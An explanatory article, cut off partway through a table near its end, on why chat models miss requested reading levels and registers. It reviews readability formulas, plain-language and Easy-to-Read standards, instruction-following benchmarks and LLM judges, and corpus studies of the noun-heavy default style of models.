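# Why Language Models Resist Instructions About Reading Level, Register and Plain Language

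## What a request for simpler language asks for

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained to answer requests. Many of those requests are about style, such as using shorter sentences or everyday words, or writing for a child or someone still learning English. The text usually changes in the direction the user asked for but often misses the requested level, and over a long conversation it can gradually return to the model's default style.

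A patient who has just learned that she has strep throat might ask a chat model to explain it at a sixth-grade level. Because she names a school grade, her request appears to be about reading level. She may also want the answer to avoid the doctor's vocabulary, which is a matter of register, and she almost certainly wants to find out quickly what to do next, which is a matter of plain language. An answer can meet any one of these needs without meeting the others.

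### Reading level, register and plain language

Reading level is how hard a text is to read, usually expressed as a US school grade or a language-learner level. Sixth graders are 11 or 12 years old. Software typically estimates the grade with a formula such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which combines average words per sentence with average syllables per word.

Register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as conversation, a news report or an academic paper. Doctors use one register with colleagues and another at home, and patients can misunderstand the first. The American Medical Association's *Health literacy and patient safety*, a manual for clinicians, recommends what some call "living room language" and lists replacements such as "high blood pressure" for "hypertension" and "not cancer" for "benign". In one of its teaching cases, a Mr. Day thought "hypertension" meant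 that he was hyperactive.

Level and register vary independently. Here is one instruction about penicillin in two registers and at two levels, with grades from the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

| Register | About grade 15 | Between grades 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Patients must complete the full ten-day course of penicillin, since premature discontinuation increases the risk of rheumatic heart disease. | Patients must take the pills for ten days, as stopping early may harm the heart. |
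| Conversational | You've really got to finish the whole ten days of penicillin, even if you're feeling totally better, because people who quit early can end up with pretty awful heart complications. | Don't quit your pills before the ten days are up, or you could end up hurting your heart. |

The chatty sentence on the left scores as badly as the clinical one, mostly because it has thirty words. Asking for a casual tone is therefore different from asking for an easy text, and a model that answers in short, stiff sentences may meet the target reading grade without sounding casual.

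Plain language is a broader idea than reading level or register. The ISO standard *Plain language* (ISO 24495-1, June 2023) defines it as communication whose wording, structure and design let the intended readers easily find what they need, understand it and use it. A text can score well on a readability formula and still fail to do this. For example, the American Medical Association's manual lists "tap your knee" as jargon and suggests "put a needle in your knee and remove fluid" instead. The Flesch-Kincaid formula rates the jargon about six grades easier because it has only three words, each of one syllable, but only the suggested wording tells a patient what is about to happen.

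### Easy-to-Read and the learner levels

Easy-to-Read is a stricter form of simple writing, for people with intellectual disabilities or reading difficulties. The best-known rules are in *Information for all* (2010) from Inclusion Europe, which represents people with intellectual disabilities and their families. The rules cover much more than sentence length. Under them, writers should put one idea in each sentence, start every sentence on a new line, and explain difficult words where they appear. They should also prefer "few" or "many" to percentages, avoid metaphors, and never use childish language or pictures when writing for adults.

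Some of this conflicts with good advice for other readers, so "make it simpler" has no single correct answer for every audience. The American Medical Association's manual describes a doctor who explains arthritis by comparing the joint to a creaky door hinge, a comparison that fits poorly with a rule against figurative language. The manual also recommends serif fonts, which Inclusion Europe rules out.

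The larger difference between plain language and Easy-to-Read is who decides whether a text has succeeded. Inclusion Europe tells writers always to involve people with intellectual disabilities in making the information, and mentions checking the text as one way they can take part. The rules in its *European Logo* allow a document to carry the official logo only if at least one person with an intellectual disability has read it and found it easy to read and understand. The document should also name its proofreaders. *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation* (Moreno and Martínez, 2026) likewise treats verification by such readers as essential to Easy-to-Read, whereas plain language addresses a broad public. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), an international standard that covers both varieties and calls the stricter one "easy language", includes expert review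 in its evaluation process but ranks evaluation with end users as the most important part.

A chat model asked to "write this in Easy-to-Read" can follow the rules on wording and layout, but its answer is strictly a draft until somebody from the intended audience has tried it. Šveřepa and El Amrani, in *We want to understand the world we live in*, report that some organisations already produce plain-language documents with AI and that the results do not always make sense.

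Language learners have their own scale, the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A1 for beginners through A2, B1, B2 and C1 to C2 for mastery. The Council of Europe's *CEFR Companion volume* adds a level below A1. The levels describe what a person can do. According to the Council of Europe's description, reproduced by the examination board Trinity College London, a learner at A1 can understand familiar everyday expressions and very basic phrases about concrete needs, and can hold a simple exchange if the other person speaks slowly and is willing to help.

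Calling a text "A2" therefore means inferring that a person at A2 could cope with it. Researchers often draw that inference from a formula. *HULAT-UC3M @ CLEARS2025 Subtask 1* (Moreno, Sanchez-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) equated an average score of 69.72 on a Spanish readability index with B1 and with the second and third years of Spanish secondary school. The index counts syllables and sentences. A 14-year-old native speaker and an adult learner at B1 may manage sentences of the same length but know very different words, so the conversion is a rough guide at best.

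### What the standards require

Before 2023, according to the International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard*, there were no universally agreed principles for judging whether a document was plain. ISO settled on four:

- Readers get what they need. The writer identifies the readers, their purpose and the setting in which they will read, and selects content accordingly.
- Readers can easily find what they need. Structure and headings show what comes next, and supplementary material stays separate.
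- Readers can easily understand what they find. This calls for familiar words, clear and concise sentences, a cohesive document and a respectful tone.
- Readers can easily use the information. The writer evaluates the document while drafting it, then with readers, and again once it is in use.

ISO contrasts this focus on readers' success with mechanical measures such as readability formulas. Word length and sentence length measure part of the third principle and almost nothing of the other three. The first principle is also hard to satisfy from a one-line prompt, because a model can't learn from "sixth grade" whether the patient wants reassurance, a dosing schedule or an account of the disease.

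The sixth-grade target comes from American health care, where it is shorthand for a range. The American Medical Association advises writing at or below the sixth-grade level, and at third to fifth grade for practices where many patients are likely to have limited literacy. AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, refers to "4th or 6th grade". MedlinePlus, the consumer health site of the National Library of Medicine, aims for fifth to eighth grade in its topic summaries. *Enhancing Health Literacy in Endourology* (Othman, Kassim and colleagues, 2026) first gives the advice of the American Medical Association and the National Institutes of Health as third to seventh grade, and later as sixth grade for the association and eighth for the institutes. Whether a leaflet at grade seven passes therefore depends on which figure a researcher adopts, and the same ambiguity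 affects studies of chat models.

The American Medical Association illustrates its advice with two handouts on strep throat. The one it rejects has 274 words at a tenth-grade level. It starts with the diagnosis and the name of the bacterium, then covers symptoms and rheumatic fever, and doesn't mention treatment until the last paragraph. The replacement has 43 words at a sixth-grade level, in three bullet points: take the pills twice a day, keep taking them for ten days even if you feel better, and stopping early can cause serious heart problems.

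The association denies that this is "dumbing down", and the rewrite is surely the better page for a patient taking the pills. But it lowered the reading grade partly by cutting more than four-fifths of the words, including the note that people allergic to penicillin can take something else. A model that must reach a sixth-grade level and keep all the content has a harder job than the handout's writer had. Users seldom make clear whether the model may leave content out.

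AHRQ warns that a text with a low reading-grade score is not necessarily easy to understand. Its *Tool 11*, a guide for medical practices, describes testing materials with the people who will use them as the "gold standard."

### How a chat model is made

Developers train a chat model in stages, and each stage affects how the model writes. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a vast collection of web pages, books and other text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) at every position. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the tokens that actually followed become slightly more probable. The pretrained model can continue a nursery rhyme or a cardiology abstract in the style in which it began, but it is not yet an assistant. Given the patient's question about strep throat, it might well produce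 five more questions, like those on a web forum page.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests together with good answers and train the model further on those examples. In preference feedback, people, or a model in their place, compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. One common method trains a separate reward model to predict those choices, then trains the assistant to make high-scoring answers more probable. Another, direct preference optimisation, uses the pairs without a reward model. Calleja, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *Text Adaptation to Plain Language and Easy Read via Automatic Post-Editing Cycles*, tried both examples and preferences on a small open model, with about 2,100 Spanish documents for each of the two kinds of simple writing. For fine-tuning they used human adaptations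 as the example answers. For the preference step they paired each human adaptation, as the better answer, with the model's own unaided attempt. General-purpose chat models go through the same kinds of training on requests of every sort, and the procedure sets a reading level only if the developers build one into the examples or comparisons. When a user later types "sixth grade", those words become part of the model's input and change which tokens are likely to come next.

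### Three ways to miss the reader

Suppose the patient asks only what strep throat is, and the answer reads like a college textbook. The difficulty comes from the model's default style, or stylistic prior, which is how it writes when no style is requested. The model hasn't ignored an instruction, because she gave none about style. To study this default, researchers have to measure answers to ordinary questions that don't request a style.

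If she does name sixth grade and the answer comes back at ninth, or at third, the failure is one of calibration, meaning how closely the level of the text matches the level requested. One measure of calibration is the hit rate, the share of texts that fall inside the requested band. Calibration is a stricter test than improvement. Othman and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite 21 urology leaflets "to an eighth-grade reading level or lower". The originals were at roughly grades nine to eleven and the new versions at grades four to six. The rewrites complied because the prompt set eighth grade as a ceiling. If it had asked for exactly eighth grade, the same texts would have been two to four grades too easy.

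The last case is drift, in which replies move away from the requested level over the course of a conversation. The first two replies are at a sixth-grade level, as she asked. A few questions later, the sentences are longer and the clinical terms are back, although she never withdrew the request. An experiment that scores only one reply cannot detect drift.

A model "resists" an instruction about reading level when its output tends to miss the level the user asked for, whether the text is too difficult or too simple. The word doesn't imply that the model intends this or refuses the request, since a model can accept the request in its first line and miss the level in the next.

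## How reading level and instruction-following are measured

To show that a model missed the requested reading level, a researcher first has to measure the level of its answer. Most researchers use a readability formula. Some use a classifier, a program that has learned from graded examples to sort texts into levels, and others ask another language model to grade the text. AI developers test how well models follow instructions in general with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a scoring method. The two kinds of measurement are largely separate, so a model can do very well on a popular benchmark without anyone having checked how hard its answers are to read.

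### The Flesch-Kincaid grade

J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues published the formula in 1975, after testing how well US Navy personnel understood passages from their training manuals. In full, it is:

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Here it is at work on two ways of sending a patient to hospital:

| | "The physician recommended immediate hospitalization." | "The doctor said to go to the hospital now." |
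|---|---|---|
| Words | 5 | 9 |
| Syllables | 18 | 12 |
| 0.39 × words per sentence | 1.95 | 3.51 |
| 11.8 × syllables per word | 42.48 | 15.73 |
| Grade, after subtracting 15.59 | 28.8 | 3.7 |

The doctor's sentence is almost twice as long but gets a much lower grade because its words are short. The formula has no upper limit, so a single sentence full of long words can score 28, which is higher than any real school grade. Long and short words average out over a page, so the score is more meaningful for a passage than for a sentence.

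Cutting ten words from the average sentence lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 3.9, and cutting a third of a syllable from the average word lowers it by about as much. At 20 words a sentence, a writer can reach grade 6 only by averaging about 1.17 syllables a word, so nearly all the words must have one syllable. At 12 words a sentence, the average can rise to 1.43. Medical terms quickly push a text over that limit, since "penicillin" alone has four syllables.

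Rudolf Flesch's older Reading Ease score uses the same two averages but runs the other way, so that easier texts score higher:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A score between 70 and 80 corresponds roughly to seventh grade.

### What the other formulas count

The other common formulas also combine a measure of the words with a measure of the sentences:

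| Formula | What it counts in the words | What it counts in the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gunning Fog | Share of words with three or more syllables | Words per sentence |
| SMOG | Number of words with three or more syllables | Nothing beyond fixing the sample at 30 sentences |
| Coleman-Liau | Letters per 100 words | Sentences per 100 words |
| ARI (Automated Readability Index) | Characters per word | Words per sentence |
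| Dale-Chall | Share of words outside a list of about 3,000 that most fourth graders know | Words per sentence |

Dale-Chall is the only one with any information about vocabulary, so it alone would count a short technical word such as "stent" as hard.

The formulas can disagree by several grades. Fog is 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of long words), and it puts the doctor's sentence at grade 8.0 because "hospital" is one long word in nine. ARI is 4.71 × characters per word + 0.5 × words per sentence − 21.43, which gives the same sentence a grade of 0.3. A sample this short exaggerates the spread, but gaps of a grade or more are common on full pages too. A researcher who reports that a model wrote "at a sixth-grade level" needs to name the formula, and ideally the software, because programs differ in how they estimate syllables and in whether they treat a bulleted list without full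 stops as one long sentence.

### Lower grades for worse text

None of these formulas takes account of word order or meaning. Shuffle the doctor's sentence into nonsense and it still scores 3.7. Nobody would write that for a patient, but a more ordinary edit causes a similar problem:

- "Take the tablet with food because it can upset your stomach." This has 11 words and 15 syllables, and scores 4.8.
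- "Take the tablet with food. It can upset your stomach." This has 10 words and 13 syllables in two sentences, and scores 1.7.

Splitting the sentence lowers its measured reading level by three grades, but it also removes "because", the only word that showed the patient why the food matters. Worse, "it" may now mean the food, so a patient could conclude that eating will upset her stomach. Skilled readers will probably infer the missing link, but the readers who most need simple text are the least likely to do so.

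Words such as "because", "although" and "unless" make sentences longer, so anyone who edits a text to lower its reading grade has a reason to cut them. Software that rewrites a text until the formula gives the target grade may cut them too.

### How well formulas agree with people

Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, compared 23 automatic measures with reading levels assigned by people on five sets of English texts. For each set they calculated Kendall's tau, which is based on whether the measure and the people put each pair of texts in the same order. A tau of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no relation. The table leaves out minus signs, which appear only because some scales run from hard to easy.

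| Texts | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Number of difficult words | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Literary and informational excerpts | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4's answers to "why" questions | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Hand-picked answers to "why" questions | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| School science explanations | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, instructed to label each text as elementary, high school or graduate. It did better than the Flesch-Kincaid grade on every set. A simple count of difficult words also did better than Flesch-Kincaid on every set except the hand-picked answers. On GPT-4's answers, even total word count did better than the formula, scoring 0.46, because raters tended to place longer explanations at higher levels.

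Part of the reason is that raters considered things that readability formulas don't measure. Belem and colleagues classified the reasons people gave for their ratings of 90 GPT-4 explanations. Wording came up in 72, the amount of detail in 37, sentence structure in 34, the stage of schooling at which the topic is taught in 28, and examples or analogies in 11. Formulas capture some of the wording through syllable counts and some of the structure through sentence length, but they don't measure topic, detail or analogy. An explanation of protein folding may be too hard for a ten-year-old even if every word has one syllable.

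Models do not always measure readability better, though. The worst of the 23 measures was a trained model whose "readability" score covers clarity and coherence as well as vocabulary. Belem and colleagues suspect it gave most of the texts the same rating because nearly all of them were clear and coherent. Another model, prompted for a score from 0 to 100, gave 81% of the school science texts one of three scores. Even the best correlation in the study was 0.73.

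The summaries of scientific papers are labeled with the level the expert writer was aiming at, the school texts with the grade of their curriculum, and the other sets with raters' opinions about difficulty. None of these human judgments comes from testing whether a reader at that level understood the text, which is the evidence the plain-language standards call for.

Readability formulas are still useful for measuring sentence and word length, because anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. A drop from grade 11 to grade 6 means shorter sentences, shorter words or both, but it is weaker evidence that a sixth grader could follow the text.

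### Comparing a rewrite with human versions

Another approach is to compare the model's text with versions that people wrote. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, held in 2023 and 2024, in which teams built systems to rewrite the abstracts of medical papers for the public. For the 2023 round, the organisers made the comparison unusually fair by preparing four human versions of each of 400 abstracts, so that a system could match any of several good answers.

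Software scored the systems' output by its similarity to these references. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that two texts share. SARI, a measure designed for text simplification, scores which words the system kept, added and deleted. BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings, so a good synonym can raise the score. Experts in science writing then rated the output for 40 abstracts, judging every sentence for simplicity and three sentences from each abstract for accuracy.

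The measures that count shared words correlated poorly with the experts' ratings of both simplicity and accuracy. SARI was among the worst, although it was designed to evaluate simplification. BERTScore did much better. One of the organisers' own entries, a prompted language model, had the highest expert score of the seven systems in the first round of rating but came fifth on SARI. Ondov and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the fact that a writer can explain a term, replace it, generalise it or leave it out, and four references cover only a few of the possibilities. In 2024 they spent the money on more expert ratings instead of writing references.

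Those later ratings also show that a simplicity or accuracy score can be misleading on its own. The most accurate system of 2024 scored 97.7 out of 100 for accuracy but 48.8 for simplicity, the second-lowest simplicity score in the competition. Another system scored 87.6 for simplicity but only 73.2 for completeness.

PLABA's comparison of metrics did not include readability formulas, so its result is evidence against word overlap but not against Flesch-Kincaid. It does rule out an obvious alternative to the formulas: collecting a few good human rewrites and measuring how far a text is from them.

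### Classifiers for learner levels

Researchers can measure CEFR levels by training a classifier on texts that already have a level, such as passages from language exams. *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) describes one such classifier in detail. TSAR 2025 was a competition in which systems rewrote English passages at A2 or B1, and the organisers needed to check the level of thousands of rewrites.

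The final evaluator runs three versions of the same small language model and keeps the most confident prediction. One version was trained on 650 English documents, one on about 13,500 English sentences and documents, and one on about 57,000 texts in several languages. On held-out texts, the evaluator reached a weighted F1 of 0.89. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of texts labelled B1, for example, that really are B1 with the share of real B1 texts that the classifier found.

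The evaluator's F1 for A1 was 0.00, so it labelled none of the A1 test texts correctly. This barely lowered the overall score of 0.89, which weights each level by its number of texts, because A1 texts were rare. No other level scored above 0.94, so A1 can't have made up more than about 6% of the test set. With so few examples, the zero is an uncertain estimate. A majority vote among the same three models also reached 0.89 overall and scored 0.50 on A1, but the organisers preferred the confidence rule because its average error was slightly smaller.

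The competition set no A1 targets, but the classifier's failure to recognise A1 may still have affected the results. If a system aimed for A2 and oversimplified to A1, the classifier would probably label the text A2, and the system would be scored as having met its target. The problem would be bigger in a study that used this evaluator to test requests for "a complete beginner in English", because A1 would then be the target.

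The organisers also ran the evaluator on the texts that English teachers had written for the competition at A2 and B1. The root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.6 of a level, compared with 0.34 on the held-out texts. If every miss were by exactly one level, the evaluator and the teachers would have disagreed on 36% of the texts. The evaluator may have misjudged those texts, or the teachers may have missed their target levels. The organisers call this moderate agreement and expected some divergence because CEFR levels are subjective.

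In either case, a text can agree with this classifier without being written at the right level. Several competitors used the classifier to choose among their drafts, and the best of them finished with an error of zero, far below the teachers' error.

### Benchmarks for following instructions

Zhou and colleagues released IFEval, the best-known instruction-following benchmark, in 2023. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, each of which a short program can check. A prompt might ask for at least 300 words, no commas, a title in double angle brackets or an answer entirely in lower case. *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) describes IFEval's rules as typically surface-level.

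None of the benchmark's 25 instruction types sets a reading level. The closest are limits on the number of words, sentences and paragraphs, which concern the length of the whole answer. A model could obey all of these limits and still write at the level of a medical journal. The omission is odd because a short program can calculate a readability score, which would have met the benchmark's condition that code can check each instruction.

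The best models now score close to 100% on IFEval, so researchers have been building harder tests. These often include instructions that no program can check, such as keeping a friendly tone or writing for a particular audience. For those instructions, researchers use a language model as the judge. The judge receives the request, the answer, and either a yes-or-no question or a scale. Its verdict can depend on features of the answer unrelated to the question, such as length.

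*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested 14 models on two kinds of instruction. One part of the benchmark has 1,245 conversations, each with up to three constraints that are checked by code, such as putting a keyword at an exact position. Models met 37.5% of these constraints. The other part has 1,471 tasks, each with a list of requirements, such as keeping the persona of a tour guide. Models met 90.6% of these requirements.

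The gap between 37.5% on the first part and 90.6% on the second comes mainly from the difficulty of the rules, not from judges being more lenient than programs. A program checked about a fifth of the items in the second part. Roughly 90% of the judged items passed, and the average for judged and code-checked items together was 90.6%, so the code-checked items must have passed at a broadly similar rate. Xu and colleagues took the constraints for the first part from an existing test built to be hard, while the second part asks for things that users routinely want.

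The choice of judge also matters, though less. Xu and colleagues had three models grade identical answers, and a model's share of fully correct tasks changed by an average of 7.1 percentage points depending on the judge, but the ranking of the 14 models barely changed. The judges agreed on 93% to 95% of individual items, partly because nearly every item passes. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. Judges are therefore reasonably good for ranking models but unreliable for deciding whether a particular answer did what the user asked.

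### What judges let through

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, published in October, checked their judges against people. Their benchmark asks a model to write a document from an outline and attaches rules to individual sections. Programs check things like the language, the number of emojis and the use of keywords. A judge checks the content, for instance whether a section discusses the origins of a tournament. People then labelled 305 answers to such judged rules, passing 227 and failing 78. Two of the judges they compared were Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B, both open models:

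| Judge | What it read | Passed, of the 78 that people failed | Failed, of the 227 that people passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Whole document | 68 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Relevant part only | 45 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Whole document | 74 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Relevant part only | 29 | 96 |

When given the whole document, both judges passed nearly everything. Showing them only the relevant part helped considerably, but Gemma still passed more than half of the answers that people had failed. Qwen caught more of the failures but also rejected 42% of the good answers. Goldstein and colleagues chose Gemma for the benchmark.

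None of LIFT's rules concerns reading level or tone, so these error rates may not apply to instructions about either. The remedy of cutting the document down to the section a rule covers may not help with such instructions, because a reading level usually applies to the whole answer.

LIFT also shows a risk of relying only on automated checks. When Goldstein and colleagues trained a small model on an older set of code-checked rules, its score on those rules rose to the maximum, but its median answer length fell from 114 words to 28.5. The program didn't test whether the answers were useful. Readability formulas don't test this either, so an answer like "Take the pill." scores very well whether or not it helps the reader.

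### Do judged style scores hide missed reading levels?

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) presents the benchmark that comes closest to comparing judged style with measured reading level. It contains 4,000 requests for marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and internal memos. Each request combines up to 20 rules from a set of 21 that a company might give to a writing assistant. One of the rules asks for a Flesch Reading Ease score between 70 and 80. The seven models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates below are weak evidence about the newest systems, but the differences between rules are still informative.

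| Rule | Checked by | Share of answers that passed, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the requested tone | Judge | 99% to 100% |
| Use unambiguous language | Judge | 99% to 100% |
| Have a clear purpose | Judge | 99% to 100% |
| Support every claim | Judge | 78% to 93% |
| Avoid superlatives without evidence | Judge | 66% to 79% |
| Keep sentences to 25 words | Program | Over 99% |
| Keep paragraphs short | Program | 62% to 91% |
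| Flesch Reading Ease of 70 to 80 | Program | 42% to 81% |

The judged scores for tone and clarity are almost perfect, but between a fifth and more than half of the answers have the wrong reading level. Judged style scores may therefore miss errors that a formula would find.

The pass marks were also generous. Purpura and colleagues counted any score of at least half marks as a pass. The judge scored answers from 0 to 10, so a 5 passed, although the judge's instructions define 5 as "neutral". An answer could therefore pass when it was neither in the requested tone nor clearly out of it. The programs had the same pass mark. The Reading Ease check gave partial credit for near misses, so the share of answers that scored between 70 and 80 may be lower than it appears in the table. For sentence length, an answer passed if at least half of its sentences stayed within 25 words.

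Other rows suggest that a lenient judge doesn't explain the near-perfect scores. The judge failed many answers for unsupported claims and superlatives, and the program that checked sentence length passed almost every answer, just as the judge did for tone. The rules with near-perfect scores are easy for a fluent model to satisfy. The Reading Ease target is harder because it has both a minimum and a maximum, and because the score depends on word length as well as sentence length. An email averaging 15 words a sentence and 1.6 syllables a word can keep every sentence under 25 words and still score 56, at about ninth grade. Product vocabulary adds to the difficulty. For both Llama models, Qwen3 and Mixtral, answers that included the required keywords, such as "noise cancellation" or "mindfulness", were less likely to meet the reading target.

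A judged score for tone or clarity hides missed reading levels, mostly because it measures something else. The chatty penicillin sentence in the opening section is at about grade 15, but a judge checking for conversational tone would be right to pass it, and the results would not show that it missed the requested reading level.

Neither LIFT nor the two-part benchmark of Xu and colleagues tests whether a judge would also overlook the miss when asked directly about reading level. The best evidence is favourable to judges. In Belem and colleagues' comparison, a model that sorted texts into school levels agreed with people more closely than any formula did. However, that model had to name a level without being given a target. A benchmark judge is typically told what the user asked for and then decides whether the answer complies, and LIFT's results suggest that judges approve answers too readily.

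A proper test would apply both the formula and the judges to the same answers. Researchers would request a sixth-grade text, run the formula, ask one judge to name the level and another whether the text met the request, and then test what sixth graders understood. Without the last step, researchers couldn't tell whether the judge or the formula was wrong when the two disagreed.

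## How models write when no style is requested

A readability formula can grade an answer in the model's default style, but it can't show whether the text resembles a conversation, a news report or a journal article. Linguists count grammatical features to describe register.

### Counting grammar

The linguist Douglas Biber published the standard method for comparing registers in 1988. He picked 67 features, such as pronouns, past-tense verbs and contractions, and compared how often they occurred in 23 registers. Many of the features rise and fall together. Texts with a lot of second-person pronouns also tend to have more present-tense verbs, more verbs such as "assume" and "believe", and shorter words. Biber used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of features that vary together, to reduce the 67 features to six dimensions. The best known runs from "involved" language,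 as in conversation, to "informational" language, as in a technical report. Another measures how narrative a text is.

Software now counts the grammatical features of a text. In an example from *Neurobiber* (Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the program labels "It doesn't seem likely" as containing the pronoun "it", a present-tense verb, a contraction, a negation and an adjective. It then calculates how often each label occurs per 100 or 1,000 words.

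Here is one warning written in two ways, with a few of the counts:

| | "If you stop taking your pills early, you might get sick again, and it could hurt your heart." | "Early termination of the treatment may allow reinfection, increasing the probability of heart complications." |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, including "your" | 5 | 0 |
| Nominalizations | 0 | 5 |
| Present participle clauses | 0 | 1 |
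| Letters per word | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Words | 18 | 14 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 5.2 | 16.8 |

A nominalization is a noun made from a verb or an adjective. In the noun-heavy warning, "stop" becomes "termination" and "get sick" becomes "reinfection", and the text no longer mentions the person who does these things. The participle clause, which begins with "increasing", adds another statement without starting a new sentence.

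The noun-heavy version has four fewer words but scores more than eleven grades higher, because nominalizations are long words. A model that writes this way by default starts far above a sixth-grade reading level.

### A noun-heavy default

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) used Biber's features to compare models' writing with people's. They collected 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They asked each model to continue the first passage for 500 words in the same style, tone and diction, then compared the result with the human author's second passage. They repeated this on another collection of the same size.

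The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3. The Llama models came in two sizes, each with a base version, which had only pretraining, and an instruction-tuned version, which also had post-training.

GPT-4o used present participle clauses at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalizations at 2.1 times. It also joined phrases with "and" 1.9 times as often as people did. It used the passive without a named actor, which style guides often blame for stiff prose, about half as often as people did. Some of its vocabulary was also odd, with "tapestry" appearing in 23% of its texts across a collection that included news and academic articles.

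Instruction-tuned models wrote less like humans than base models did. The tuned Llama models overused participle clauses and nominalizations, as GPT-4o did, while the base versions stayed close to human rates. Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish each model's text from human text using only the grammatical features. One type of classifier was right about 75% of the time for base Llama and more than 90% of the time for the tuned models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was no closer to human style than the 8-billion-parameter one.

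Each model in this experiment had a long sample of human prose and an instruction to match it, so the experiment isn't a pure test of the default style. The noun-heavy style persisted despite both, which suggests the tendency is strong. But the task suits base models, because pretraining teaches them to continue a passage.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar experiment with 16 models in English and Czech. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style. Its text differed from the original by about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. Most models shifted texts from involved towards informational language. They also replaced references that depend on the situation with explicit ones, such as "over there" with "in the hospital". The models reproduced narrative style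 more easily. All of them did worse in Czech, where the best was about as far from human style as the worst were in English.

The same tendency appears when people use a model to help with their own writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays people wrote with a language model had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays they wrote alone. Even when asked to make minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. Human editors typically changed the rate of any word class by less than 5%.

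### Five registers without a sample to copy

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing how models write by default. Its main experiment gave the models no human text. The prompt described only a situation, such as an online forum where members write stories from one another's ideas, and the model had to infer a suitable register.

The researchers covered five registers: British conversation, introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions, forum stories and BBC news. All the human texts predate ChatGPT's release. The seven models, all open and instruction-tuned, were Apertus 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 in two sizes and Gemma 3 in two sizes.

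For each register, Nieth and colleagues compared 600 texts from each model with 600 human texts on all 67 features at once. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, works like this:

Squared distance = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

If a model's texts have the same mix of features as the human texts, the three averages are nearly equal, so the result is close to zero. Comparing two samples of human texts typically gave a result below about 0.0025, and every model exceeded that in every register. Conversation was much harder to match than wikiHow instructions, and all seven models wrote dialogue that was less involved than real conversation.

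Several differences from human writing appeared almost everywhere:

| Feature | Models compared with people | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | Longer | None |
| Present participle clauses | More | Both Qwen models on stories |
| Nominalizations | More | Both Qwen models on stories |
| Adjectives before nouns | More | Both Qwen models on stories |
| Past tense | Less | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on stories |

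Word length was the only difference without an exception, and it directly affects the Flesch-Kincaid grade. Other habits appeared in only one register. In conversation, for example, all the models overused constructions like "the doctor to whom I spoke", which few people say aloud.

The Qwen models were exceptions even though they had also been through post-training, so a noun-heavy style is common after post-training but not inevitable. They were the closest to human writing on conversation, stories and news, while Apertus was closest on research papers and wikiHow instructions. Anyone choosing a model for its natural style would therefore need to know the register first.

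Giving the models up to three human examples usually helped only a little, although Llama 3.1 8B improved sharply on stories and news. Rewording the prompts for conversation did not change the ranking of the models. The study's main gap is that it tested none of the commercial chatbots most people use.

### Markdown and em dashes

The default also includes layout and punctuation. Chat models often produce headings, bullet points and bold text that nobody requested. They write these in Markdown, a notation that marks bold text, for example, with two asterisks on each side.

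Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted these features in essays by twelve models on ten everyday topics. In one condition the prompt simply requested a 1,000-word essay. In the other it also demanded flowing prose and banned Markdown, headings, bullets, bold text and lists. The figures below are rates per 1,000 words for six of the models:

| Model | Markdown features, plain request | Em dashes, plain request | Em dashes, Markdown banned |
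|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 3.53 | 0.00 |
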